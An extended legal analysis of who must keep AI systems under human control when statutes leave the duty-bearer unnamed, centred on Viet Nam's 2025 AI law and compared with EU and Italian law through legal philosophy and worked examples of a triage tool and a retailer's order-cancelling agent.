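# Who must keep AI under human control when the law does not say

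## What a missing duty-bearer is, and where laws leave one out

Several recent laws on artificial intelligence (AI) require that the technology serve people and stay under human control. One is Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which the National Assembly passed on 10 December 2025 and which took effect on 1 March 2026. *Vietnam's first standalone AI law*, an overview from IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, describes it as close to the European Union's AI Act because it sorts systems by risk and uses similar concepts. Article 4 sets out the law's basic principles. Under Article 4(2), AI serves people and does not replace their authority and responsibility. TheAI Law also requires human control over every decision and action of an AI system, and the ability for people to intervene.

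Neither sentence names anyone who has to bring this about. In the Vietnamese original, the National Assembly's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), the grammatical subject of the first sentence is "Trí tuệ nhân tạo" (artificial intelligence). Article 3 defines that term as the electronic performance of human intellectual capacities, so the subject is a process rather than a legal person, and no court can fine it or order it to do anything. The second sentence opens with two verbs, "Bảo đảm duy trì" (ensure the maintenance of), and has no subject.

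A duty-bearer is the person or organisation that the law requires to do something and holds responsible for not doing it. A provision that states a requirement without identifying a duty-bearer, such as Article 4(2), is an unaddressed principle.

### What the translators put in the gap

Vietnamese lets a writer drop the subject when the context supplies it, so the missing subject is not in itself a drafting error. Article 5 of the same law also uses clauses that begin with verbs, but its heading refers to the policies "of the State", so the reader knows who is to adopt them. The heading of Article 4 refers to fundamental principles "in AI activities", a field of work that could include almost anybody.

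An English sentence usually needs a subject, and translations of Article 4(2) differ in how they handle the missing one. The government's version, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), keeps AI as the subject of the first sentence and turns the second into a bare infinitive, "To ensure the maintenance of". LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), from a legal database, begins both sentences with "Ensuring", which removes the subject from the first as well. Yet in the summary on the same page, AI is the party that "must ensure" human rights and privacy. SGGP's newspaper article *Vietnam enters new era with human-centered AI law* has a subject in the human control clause itself, "It ensures the maintenance of human control", where "it" can only be AI. Read literally, that clause makes AI responsible for keeping itself under human control.

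The translation with most to offer a lawyer is Viet Nam News' *Law No. 134/2025/QH15 On Artificial Intelligence*. Its translators took the subject from the heading, so that "Artificial intelligence activities" serve humans and ensure human control. Activities have people behind them. Article 1 defines them as the research, development, provision, deployment and use of AI systems, and Article 2 applies the law to the agencies, organisations and individuals that take part. This is probably the most natural way to complete the Vietnamese sentence. It also binds everyone at once, from the laboratory to the person typing a question, with no division of the work between them. (The government's English version of Article 2 leaves out the Vietnamese agencies, which the original includes. Someone who relied on it might conclude that the law does not reach state bodies.)

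The translations also differ on what the principle requires. Article 4(2) uses the noun "kiểm soát", which Viet Nam News and LuatVietnam both translate as "control". The government's translation uses "oversight" there, but in Article 7(4), which bans disabling human safeguards, it translates the same noun as "control" and uses "oversight" for a different noun, "giám sát". Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design for "giám sát" and intervention, and the government's translation again uses "oversight". Because of the slip in Article 4(2), an English reader finds oversight and intervention in both the principle and the design duty, and may conclude that meeting the duty also meets the principle, although the principle is wider in Vietnamese.

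The Viet Nam News translation also leaves out the word "ability". The original requires the *ability* to intervene in every decision, which a stop switch can satisfy. The translation requires "human control and intervention over all decisions", which on its face would take a human reviewer for every output. A looser paraphrase by the law firm Viet An Law instead weakens the requirement, turning the duty into a "right to oversight" and limiting it to "important decisions".

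The National Assembly adopted the Vietnamese text, and none of these renderings changes it. They are still useful as evidence that the drafters left open who was supposed to act, because each professional reader of the same two sentences had to decide.

### Four forms of the same omission

Many drafters besides Viet Nam's have written principles without saying who must follow them. These principles take at least four forms, and the form affects how hard it is to work out the duty-bearer afterwards.

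One place a law can leave out the duty-bearer is in a statement of purpose. A 2021 amendment to Chile's Constitution placed scientific and technological development at the service of people. The clause describes what development is for without naming who must ensure it, so a reader has to argue that it binds any particular developer.

The duty-bearer can also be missing from a law's list of principles, which is usually near the front of the statute. Article 4 of the Vietnamese law and Article 3 of Italy's 2025 AI law are both lists of this kind. Such lists tend to mix things that only a state could guarantee, such as the national interest, with things that only an engineer could build in, so it is difficult to name one duty-bearer for every item.

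The third form is a requirement on the product. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems "shall be designed and developed" so that people can oversee them. The passive voice lets English drafters leave out who must act, which Vietnamese drafters do by dropping the subject. Article 13(1) of the Vietnamese law similarly requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment before use. This gap is usually the easiest to close, because a product has a maker and a seller, and another article is likely to mention them. Article 13(2) closes part of the gap by leaving the assessment of most high-risk systems to the provider.

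The last kind of gap is a right granted without naming who must honor it. Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by a machine alone. The paragraph does not specify who must refrain from making such a decision or put a person in the loop.

In *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity* (2023), the philosopher of law Julian Jonker offers a plausible explanation of why legislators write like this. People who campaign for protection frame it as broadly as their ambition and leave policymakers to refine it. Bills of rights favour short formulas built on an abstract noun such as "security", which covers many particular actions. Talk of duties tends to be more specific, since anyone who has a duty wants to know exactly what to do. "Human control" is the same kind of abstract noun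 as "security". Parliaments can easily agree on it, partly because nobody in the room has yet been given the duty to maintain it.

### The candidates, and what they would have to do

Article 3 of the Vietnamese law defines five parties. If a hospital uses AI to rank patients in its emergency department, the company that trains the underlying model is the *developer*, a term that covers whoever designs, builds, trains, tests or fine-tunes a system and has direct control over its methods, training data or parameters. The software firm that sells the ranking tool under its own brand is the *provider*, whether or not it built the tool. The hospital is the *deployer*, because it uses the tool under its own control in professional work. The nurse who reads the ranking is a *user*, and a patient who waits longer because of the ranking is an *affected person*.

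These are roles, and one organisation can hold several. A hospital that fine-tunes the model on its own records also becomes a developer. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is a user but does not meet the definition of deployer. EU law often uses "deployer" for the user's role, so comparing the two systems requires some care.

The noun "kiểm soát" (control) occurs in two of the five definitions in Article 3. The developer has direct control over the technical substance, and the deployer has control over the system in use. These definitions are weak evidence that Article 4(2) applies only to those two parties, because they define roles and impose no duty on anyone. They do correctly reflect that more than one party normally has control over an AI system.

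What each of them would have to do depends on what "control" includes. From here on, *human control* means people's ability to direct, supervise, correct and stop an AI system. It includes *human oversight*, which is monitoring the system and understanding what it does, and *human intervention*, which is overriding, changing or stopping a decision or action. A nurse who can see the ranking and the reasons for it but cannot change the order has oversight without intervention. A nurse who can move a patient up the list but doesn't know why the tool put him at the bottom can intervene but lacks oversight. The hospital's managers can restrict the tool to minor injuries or switch it off permanently, which are powers of control that no individual nurse has. Statutes use these terms differently. The EU AI Act's definition of "human oversight" is broader than the one used here because it includes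 the power to stop a system.

### Whether a right can exist before anyone owes the duty

Suppose the patient objects that nobody was in a position to correct the ranking. Did the patient have a right to have somebody in that position? Lawyers usually approach such questions with concepts that the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1913. His article is among the most cited in law, and US Supreme Court justices have drawn on it, according to the annotated edition *Wesley Hohfeld's Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*.

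Hohfeld's central thesis is that a right in the strict sense, or claim, is the same legal relation as a duty, described from the other party's side. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty towards X to stay off. In Jonker's general form, S has a right against T that T do something if and only if T owes S a duty to do it. "Patients have a right to human control of medical AI" identifies who holds the right but not who owes the duty, and it describes the required action only vaguely. On Hohfeld's account, it is therefore not yet a claim against anyone.

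Hohfeld's equivalence holds only for duties that one party owes to another, and not all duties are of that kind. Article 10 of Viet Nam's statute requires a provider to notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of a system's risk class. The ministry can insist on this, but it is far from obvious that an individual patient could. Identifying the duty-bearer therefore does not settle who may complain. Hohfeld also distinguished having a duty from being exposed to one. When an official has a legal *power* to impose a duty on a company, the company is under what he called a liability, a term that does not refer to compensation here. A provider that has no duty of human control may therefore still be open to having one imposed later.

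The philosopher Onora O'Neill drew a strict conclusion from the link between rights and duties about welfare rights, which are rights to goods or services such as food or health care. *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996) gives her fullest version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. A right is something its holder can claim, and a claim needs an addressee. If nobody could even in principle identify who has violated a supposed right, there is nothing to claim.
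2. Rights against interference pass this test without any institutions. Everyone has the duty not to assault me, so whoever assaults me has violated my right.
3. Rights to goods and services do not pass it so easily. Not everyone can provide food or care to everyone else, so somebody has to allocate the work.
4. Until an institution has done so, an unfed person cannot point to anyone in particular who has failed in a duty.
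5. Until then, therefore, the person has no claimable right, however solemn the declaration.

In a later essay, *Global justice*, O'Neill (2004) added a condition of feasibility. She argued that a right is taken seriously only if those who must meet the matching obligations can do so, and that it is no use assuming states will secure a right if they lack the power. She therefore looked beyond states to a wider range of possible "agents of justice".

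O'Neill was writing about poverty, but human control of AI fits her third premise. Somebody has to build the stop function, train the staff and pay a person to watch the screen. The Vietnamese law also contains an example of her second premise, the ban in Article 7(4) on obstructing or disabling mechanisms of human control. This ban does not need to be assigned to anyone in particular, because anyone can comply by leaving the mechanisms alone, but somebody must first have installed them.

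Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, rejected the first premise. In *The Nature of Rights*, a chapter of his book *The Morality of Freedom* (Raz 1988), he argued that a person has a right if some aspect of their well-being, an interest, is a sufficient reason for holding one or more other people to be under a duty. The right is then the ground of the duty and distinct from it, so one can be sure that a right exists without being sure who has the duty. In Raz's example, one may know that every child has a right to education and have no view on whether the primary responsibility lies with the parents or with the community. If it lies with the parents, the community has no duty to provide free schooling for all. Raz held that a person who cannot say where the responsibility lies has an incomplete grasp of what the right implies, but still understands that the child has it.

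He also thought that a right can always give rise to new duties. The right to political participation is old, but he argued that modern states with large bureaucracies are the only ones where it justifies a duty on government to publish its plans before it decides. An account that equates a right with the duties already established under it cannot explain how the right gives rise to new ones.

On Raz's view, if competing considerations are so strong that nobody could justifiably have a duty, there is no right either. Preda (2024) argues that in theories like Raz's, one starts with an interest, weighs it against competing considerations, and concludes that there is a right only by establishing some duties. Anyone who claims a right to human control must therefore show that some party has a duty to act, even if they cannot yet say which party.

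Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher, used a Scottish inheritance statute to argue that a legal right can exist without a matching duty. Under the Succession Act of 1964, the children of someone who dies without a will have a right to the estate. They have this right before any court has appointed an executor, when nobody yet has the job of distributing the property. The right already has a legal effect during that interval, because a person with a right in a solvent estate has priority when a court confirms an executor.

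Jonker defends Hohfeld with a small change of wording. The duty exists, and it falls on "whoever will be appointed" executor. A right against an unspecified person then matches a duty with an unspecified bearer, so the apparent mismatch disappears. The same could be said of AI, with the duty of human control falling on whoever provides or deploys the system. But the Scottish solution works in practice because Scots law has a procedure for appointing executors, so everyone knows how the duty-bearer will be chosen, and roughly when. Article 4(2) of the Vietnamese law has no such procedure of its own. Articles 9 to 14 each end with an instruction to the Government to issue detailed rules, but Article 4 does not.

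### What a court could do with such a text

Suppose the patient in the earlier case sues the hospital, and Article 4(2) is the only relevant law.

A judge persuaded by O'Neill would look elsewhere, in a regulation, a licence or a contract, for who holds the duty. If none of them assigned it, the patient would have shown a gap in the law, but not that the hospital breached it. The hospital could point to the software firm and the firm to the developer, and the judge would have no standard for choosing among them. It would be honest to dismiss the claim, perhaps noting that the legislature had left the law incomplete. Even if the judge did find a duty-bearer, the duty would still have to be feasible, and a hospital that cannot examine how the tool works may be unable to fulfil it.

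A judge who followed Raz would first ask whether the patient's interest in having someone able to correct the ranking is weighty enough to justify a duty on anybody. If it is, principles of responsibility must determine the order in which the possible duty-bearers are responsible. One starting point is Raz's remark that some interests can be satisfied only by certain people. Only the hospital can put a nurse with authority beside the screen, and only the software firm can add an override button to the tool it sells, so the judge could assign each the part of the duty that only it can carry out.

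This would create a new duty rather than find one in Article 4(2), and many who rely on the idea that a right can ground a duty claim too much for it. Raz was explicit that where a legal right exists but the law does not recognise the further duty, that duty is only a moral one. The right gives Parliament or the courts a reason to impose the duty in law, and when they do so "they will be making new law", on a ground that existing law supplies. In Hohfeld's terms, the hospital was under a liability until the judgment and has a duty from then on. Whether a court may make law in this way depends on the constitution. Where it may not, the ministry that drafts the regulations has the same reason to impose the duty.

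So on either view, a judge cannot go straight from the principle to the defendant, because the text lacks a necessary premise about who is responsible. Both views make ability to act part of that premise, but they differ on what happens when no legislator or regulator has supplied it. On O'Neill's view the claim fails, while on Raz's a court with the authority to do so may supply the premise itself. O'Neill's view seems stronger when the claimant wants money or a penalty for past conduct, because the hospital could not have known that the duty was its own. Raz's view better explains why courts and regulators keep attaching duties to such clauses anyway, and it is easier to defend when the order concerns only what the hospital must do from now on.

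Article 4(2) raises a further difficulty that neither philosopher had to deal with, because it does not mention a right. It requires that control be maintained, but leaves open whether this is for the benefit of patients, the public or the state. Each of the legal routes examined from here on has to answer four questions: who is bound, to do what, towards whom, and with what consequence. Article 11(1) of the Vietnamese law, on chatbots and similar systems, answers them more fully. It requires the provider to design the system so that people can tell they are dealing with a machine. The beneficiaries are evidently the users, though whether a user could sue is less certain, and the consequence of a breach has to come from another part of the law. On human control, Article 4(2) answers the second question with an abstract noun and leaves the other three unanswered.

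## How Viet Nam's AI law assigns human control, and where it does not

Article 4(2) does not say who must keep AI under human control, but other parts of the law may. Article 2 covers everyone who takes part in AI activities in Viet Nam, including foreign companies. Article 1(2) exempts activities that serve only defence, security or cryptography, so the law does not require human control over a purely military system. For everyone else, the duties depend mostly on whether a system counts as high, medium or low risk.

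### What each party must do for a high-risk system

Article 14 of Viet Nam's AI law comes closest to dividing human control among named parties. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can monitor them and intervene. Deployers must monitor the system in operation, keep it within its intended purpose and ensure that people can still intervene. Users must follow the operating procedures and technical instructions, and promptly report incidents to the deployer. A judge who followed Raz might divide the work similarly.

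The law gives users only a small role in human control. Article 14(3) does not require them to override a bad output, and it forbids unauthorised interference that changes the system's features. A nurse who moves one patient up the list probably does not break that rule, because she corrects a single output, but she might if she lowers the threshold that the tool uses for everyone. How much she may override depends largely on the hospital's procedures.

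Developers have no duty under Article 14 unless they are also providers, deployers or users. But Article 4(2) requires that people be able to inspect and supervise the development of AI systems as well as their operation. Article 14 comes closest to this by requiring providers to manage training data and keep technical records, but a provider that buys a finished model may have little to record about how someone else trained it.

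The Government added detail in Decree 142/2026. It issued the decree on 30 April 2026, with effect from the next day, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a law firm's summary. Nam Dương, in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, sets out Article 15 of the decree in English for readers of the newspaper Lao Dong. Under that article, providers must design *and maintain* mechanisms for human monitoring and intervention that suit the level of risk. On the statute alone, a provider could argue that its work on human control ended with the design. Providers must also tell deployers what the system is for, how to operate it safely and which risks they have identified. Deployers must establish and maintain mechanisms of their own, watch for deviations and limit new risks as far as their control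 extends. (The English version of clause 4 puts risk management during operation on the "developer". This looks like a mistranslation of "deployer", because the clause also tells that party to follow the provider's technical guidance.)

Article 15 of the decree still leaves companies to decide how many people must watch a system, how quickly those people must be able to stop it, and whether they must approve a decision before it takes effect.

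### Duties that do not depend on the high-risk label

Article 12(1) of the law makes developers, providers, deployers and users all responsible for a system's safety, security and reliability, and for promptly detecting and remedying incidents that could harm people, property, data or social order. These duties apply at every risk level. Article 12(1) does not mention human control, but people cannot promptly remedy an incident in a system they cannot stop or correct. The duty to remedy incidents therefore presupposes some ability to intervene, at least where such harm is possible.

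When a serious incident occurs, Article 12(2) requires developers and providers to quickly apply technical measures to fix, suspend or recall the system, and requires deployers and users to record the incident, report it and cooperate. If the hospital's ranking tool became dangerous, the software firm and the company behind the model would have the express duty to suspend it, while the hospital would mainly have to report the problem. Tilleke & Gibbins report that Decree 142 gives providers and deployers 72 hours to file a preliminary report on an urgent incident and five working days for other serious incidents. If the deployer of a high-risk system detects a risk of serious damage, the decree also requires the deployer to reduce that risk by whatever means it controls.

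Under Article 10(2) of the law, deployers must also keep a system safe and intact while they use it, whatever its risk level.

The law requires more of public bodies than of private ones. Under Article 27(2), a person who takes a decision in state management or public services keeps their authority and responsibility when they use AI, and answers for how they consider and use its output. Article 27(3) requires an agency to write an impact assessment for any system it operates that is high-risk or has a significant effect on human rights, social fairness or the public interest. The assessment must cover people's ability to monitor the system and intervene. A city housing office that uses software to rank applicants may therefore have to plan for human intervention even if the software is not high-risk, while a private landlord with the same software does not. In *Novel provisions in the Law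 on Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the People's Security Academy, Nong criticises a similar imbalance in the law's ethical duties, which fall mainly on public bodies although private systems in health care or recruitment can affect people just as much.

### How much falls outside Article 14

Article 15 covers medium-risk and low-risk systems, and it does not require anyone to keep them under human control. A medium-risk system could confuse or manipulate users because they do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. Its provider and deployer must be transparent about that, and must explain the system's operation and safety measures when authorities ask. Providers and deployers of low-risk systems must account for them only on request, and only if there are signs of a legal violation or an effect on somebody's rights and interests.

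None of these classes depends on how much a system does by itself. The medium class is about deception, so a program that never communicates with anyone can change thousands of customer accounts a day and still be classed as low-risk.

The high-risk class is also small. A system is high-risk if it is on the Prime Minister's list, according to *Thiết lập cổng dữ liệu quốc gia về AI*, a report on Decree 142 by the news agency VietnamPlus. Providers classify their own systems and are legally responsible for the accuracy of the classification. The classes apply to systems, and to a model only as part of a particular system.

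The list came with the Prime Minister's Decision 33/2026, which a deputy prime minister signed on 30 June 2026. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* counts 46 systems. *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026), in the government's online newspaper Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, gives their six sectors as education, ethnic and religious affairs, health, banking, court proceedings and transport. Transport has 31 of the systems. The other 15 include systems that automatically test and rank learners and systems that automatically decide whether to grant credit, according to the English summary in VGP's *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026).

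The health entries cover surgery, surgical robots and other machinery under automatic AI control. The tool that ranks emergency patients is therefore not on the list, but a wrong ranking could kill someone. Recruitment software is also missing, although Nong names recruitment among the high-risk uses.

This is hard to reconcile with the statute. Article 9 defines a high-risk system by the harm it could do, including significant damage to life or health, and the ranking tool seems to meet that definition. A patient could argue that a decree cannot narrow a category the National Assembly has defined, so Article 14 still applies to the tool. The hospital would reply that the Assembly itself told the Prime Minister to draw up the list, in Article 13(4), and left the details of classification to the Government. The hospital's argument is probably stronger, because a provider has to know before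 launch which rules apply, and a list is much easier to check than a general definition.

Most listed systems also do not have to meet the high-risk duties in full yet. Decision 33 takes effect on 15 August 2026, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Promulgating the List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026). VietnamPlus' *Ban hành danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo* reports that providers and deployers of listed systems already running before that date have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. Until then, these systems may keep running unless an authority finds a risk of serious harm and orders a halt. In October 2026, only listed systems that started running on or after 15 August have to meet the duties in full.

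### Whether the specific articles exhaust the principle

Article 4(2) requires human control over every decision and action of AI systems, but the duty to ensure that humans can intervene covers only the 46 listed systems and some systems in public use. This difference has two possible readings.

On the narrow reading, only Articles 12, 14 and 27 impose duties of human control. Article 4(2) states an aim, and the later articles specify who must do what about it. The best argument for this reading is that Articles 14 and 15, which are adjacent, both go through the provider, the deployer and the user in turn, but only Article 14 includes the ability to intervene. If the drafters had wanted to require that ability for low-risk systems, Article 15 was the obvious place to do so. Leaving it out also fits the law's general policy, since Article 5(2) calls for regulation in proportion to risk and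 Article 10(5) directs authorities to check low-risk systems without creating unnecessary obligations.

The narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the word "mọi" (every). If the principle requires nothing beyond the specific articles, the sentence about every decision and action is untrue of nearly all AI systems in the country.

On the broad reading, Article 2 supplies the subject that the principle lacks, much as the Viet Nam News translation does, so everyone who takes part in AI activities must maintain human control. Nong seems to lean this way, describing the principle as a legal requirement that oversight and intervention remain available throughout a system's operation. Decision 33 also gives this reading some support. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ reports that under the decision AI systems "must" satisfy the law's basic principles, and that the decision mentions human supervision, control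 and the ability to intervene during operation. The Prime Minister evidently regards the principles as requirements, but the decision, like the principle itself, does not name anyone who has to ensure human control.

A more serious problem for the broad reading is that Article 2 only sets the law's scope. It determines who can have duties under the law, while other articles set out which duties each party has. If Article 2 determined who has the duty in Article 4(2), it would do the same for Article 4(4), and every office worker who uses a chatbot would have a legal duty to promote green and sustainable AI, which is hard to believe.

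The first sentence of Article 4(2), on human authority and responsibility, can work without naming who must carry it out. Decision 33 restates it as a rule about legal effect, under which using an AI system does not change, transfer or exclude the authority and responsibility that agencies, organisations and individuals have under the law. This rule applies without anyone having to act, so a company that was responsible for a decision before it bought an AI system is still responsible afterwards. Only the second sentence, on control and intervention, requires someone to act.

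A middle course is easier to defend than either extreme. Articles 10(2) and 12(1) already name parties and apply at every risk level, and both require safety, a word that needs interpretation. A court could interpret it in the light of Article 4(2), so that keeping a system safe includes being able to stop it. The principle alone would then impose no duty on anyone, but "every" would still mean something below the high-risk class. This reading would not cover all low-risk systems, however, because it is hard to call the inability to override a film recommendation a safety problem.

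### What the ban on disabling safeguards adds

One way to test the two readings is to apply them to Article 7(4), which bans obstructing, disabling or distorting mechanisms of human monitoring, intervention and control "as provided for in this Law" (VGP's translation). On the narrow reading, the law provides for these mechanisms only under Articles 14 and 27, so the ban would protect the stop button on a surgical robot but not one on a low-risk system. On the broad reading, Article 4(2) provides for them for every AI system, so the ban would protect them all.

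The wording slightly favours the broad reading. The ban in Article 7(4) lists monitoring, intervention and control, while Article 14 provides only for human monitoring and intervention. The law mentions human control elsewhere only in the principle in Article 4(2), so if "control" in the ban refers to something the law provides for, it must refer to that principle. But Article 4(2) mentions no mechanism, and drafters often string near-synonyms together. People who could face a penalty can also fairly ask for an ambiguous ban to be read narrowly.

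The broad reading would have an odd effect, because the ban does not require anyone to install a mechanism. A company that disabled a stop button it had fitted to a low-risk system would break Article 7(4), but a company that never fitted one would not.

### A retailer's agent, first as low-risk and then as high-risk

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent, a program that acts by itself, to cancel orders that look fraudulent or that the warehouse cannot fill. A software firm sells the agent under its own brand, but the agent runs on another company's model. One night the agent misreads a stock file and cancels 3,000 paid orders. The night staff can see the cancellations but cannot pause the agent, and nobody who can pause it is on duty until eight in the morning.

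The model company is the developer, the software firm is the provider, the retailer is the deployer, the night staff are users and the customers are affected persons. *Ai phải gắn nhãn nhận biết nội dung do AI tạo ra?*, a PLO newspaper article on the labelling rules, quotes law lecturer Mai Hoàng Phước, who likewise treats online sellers as deployers when they use AI to make product images or advertisements.

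The agent is most likely low-risk. Retail is not among the six sectors on the list, and the agent does not talk to customers, so it cannot mislead them about what it is. Tilleke & Gibbins add that Decree 142 excludes certain back-end processing systems from the higher classes. If the agent also wrote to customers under a human name, it could become medium-risk. The retailer and the software firm would then have transparency duties, but still no express duty to make sure that somebody could stop the agent.

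On the narrow reading, the retailer breached no duty of human control by having no pause button and no one on duty overnight. Article 12(1) still required it to detect the fault and remedy it promptly, because three thousand cancelled orders could cost customers money if refunds are slow or the same goods now cost more elsewhere. Waiting until eight in the morning may not be prompt. Authorities could also ask the retailer for an account under Article 15(2), because the cancellations affect customers' interests, but only after the event.

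The broad reading adds a breach of Article 4(2), since for most of the night nobody could intervene in anything the agent did. Who committed the breach is much harder to say. The software firm will say that the retailer should have had a manager on call. The retailer will say that the product should have let ordinary staff pause it, and both may blame the model. At this risk level, no provision of the law divides the work of human control among them. The middle course does somewhat better because it starts from the retailer's own duty under Article 10(2) to keep the agent safe in use. The question is then whether the agent must let the night staff pause it to count as safe.

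Now assume that the Prime Minister adds order-cancelling agents to the list, and that any transition period has ended. (The retailer might also get into the high-risk class by itself. If it extended the agent to approve instalment loans for a partner bank, the entry on automatic credit decisions could apply, and Article 10(2) would require it to work with the software firm on a new classification.)

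Under this law, we can say who is at fault on the same facts once we know what went wrong. If the product had no means of pausing the agent, the software firm failed in its design duty under Article 14(1), and the conformity assessment before launch should have caught the flaw. If the product had a pause button but the retailer gave only day managers access to it, the retailer failed to keep intervention possible during use. If the night staff had access but ignored an operating procedure that required them to pause the agent, they breached their own duty as users. The model company has no duty of human control in any of these cases, though it shares the general duty of safety under Article 12(1).

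Classifying the agent as high-risk does not determine how much human control is enough. Article 14 does not require a person to check an order before the agent cancels it. A pause button that someone presses after the first 500 cancellations arguably satisfies a duty to keep intervention possible.

### What the customer can demand, and who can settle the reading

A customer whose order the agent cancelled cannot use this law to insist that a person look at her case, whichever class the agent is in. Even where the law names who must keep intervention possible, that duty is not owed to her. Nong criticises the law for giving affected people no right to an explanation of the logic behind a decision, no right to object to automated decisions and no right to request human review, and recommends that implementing regulations recognise rights to explanation and review. If the agent is high-risk,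 Article 14 gives the customer public information on how the system works, at the level of a functional description, with warnings about its risks. The fuller duty to explain how the system operates is owed to state agencies.

Article 74 of Viet Nam's 2013 Constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National Assembly the power to interpret laws, so neither the software firm nor the ministry can permanently settle which reading is correct. Decree 142 and Decision 33 are implementing rules, not interpretations in that sense. Under Article 10(4), the Ministry of Science and Technology can advise a provider that is unsure of its risk class, but that is a narrower question. A court that heard the retailer's case would have to decide how to apply Article 4(2), but an interpretation with general effect would have to come from the Standing Committee.

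More practically, Article 6(4) allows the Government and individual ministries to set safety requirements and deployment conditions for AI in the sectors they manage, as long as these are consistent with the law. The ministry responsible for trade could require every order-cancelling agent to have a pause button, and every retailer to have someone on call who is authorized to press it, without anyone having to decide what Article 4(2) means. Article 10(5) does not clearly limit what a ministry may require for low-risk systems. Retailers might cite it to object that the obligation is unnecessary, but the relevant words are about how authorities monitor and inspect such systems.

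## How interpreters supply the missing subject in EU, Italian and US law

Where no ministry has settled by regulation who must keep AI under human control, judges and lawyers have to work it out from existing texts. In the EU, they can follow a cross-reference from a requirement that names no responsible party to an article that does. In Italy, they have to read a principle of human control together with a clause that limits its effect. The US Supreme Court has sometimes held that the missing subject does not matter.

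### From Article 14 of the EU AI Act to a named party

Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, but it does not say who must design them that way. The European Commission's online text of *Article 14* places the provision in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 16(a), which Springlex's *Article 16 Obligations of providers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems comply with Section 2. Providers are therefore responsible for every requirement in that section that does not say who must meet it. The Vietnamese law has no equivalent provision for the principles in its Article 4.

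The tool that ranks emergency patients is a useful test because Viet Nam's high-risk list omits it, while Annex III of the EU Act includes emergency triage systems. In the EU, the software firm that sells the tool must therefore deliver it so that the overseer can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret the ranking, override it and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

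Article 14(3) divides human oversight between the firm that provides an AI tool and the hospital that deploys it. The provider builds some oversight measures into the tool, where that is technically feasible, and identifies others for the hospital to carry out. Either kind may be enough on its own. Recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, confirms that the provider should identify the measures before the sale, so the hospital's share of oversight depends largely on a decision the provider has already made. But the measures have to match the system's risks and autonomy, and those left to the hospital have to be appropriate for a hospital to implement.

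*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers such as the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that assigns a nurse to oversee the tool but does not let her change the order breaches this duty, even if the tool has a good override button. If the hospital has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Article 26 imposes no duty on the nurse herself. It also does not set how many people must oversee the tool, because Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

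As in Viet Nam, these duties apply only to systems classified as high-risk. The retailer's agent that cancels orders is not in any Annex III category, so Articles 14 and 26 would not require anyone to be able to pause it.

### When another company becomes the provider

The cross-reference leads to "the provider", and Article 25 can change who that is. Under the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. It also takes them on if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 25*. In the rebranding case only, a contract can allocate the obligations differently, so two companies can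 agree which of them is responsible for the design.

A hospital that retrains the ranking tool on its own records could become a provider by the second route. It would still be a deployer, as Shoosmiths' *EU AI Act defining key roles in the value chain* confirms, and would be responsible for both the override function and the person who uses it.

The third route produces stranger results. cdbf.ch, a Swiss banking-law site, gives the example of a bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rate the credit of someone living in the EU and tells that person the result. The bank then owes the design duties for a chatbot it did not design and may be unable to inspect.

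Legislators evidently saw this problem. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Under the amended Article 25(2), the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must give its successor enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing. The Omnibus also made breaches of these duties punishable by a fine.

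But the duty to help disappears if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can say this in its terms of use. The bank that ignores those terms still becomes the provider, but has no right to documentation under this paragraph. The rule is a weak way to secure human control, because it gives the design duty to the party that knows least about the design. It is arguably fair to the chatbot company, which never agreed to supply a credit-rating tool.

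The developer of an underlying model has a more limited duty, which is to help the provider with oversight rather than to ensure it. Article 25(4) requires a provider and its suppliers, including model developers, to set out in a written agreement what information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

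### Duties that have names but do not yet apply

As of October 2026, none of these duties on high-risk systems applies. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as employment, education and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety legislation. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

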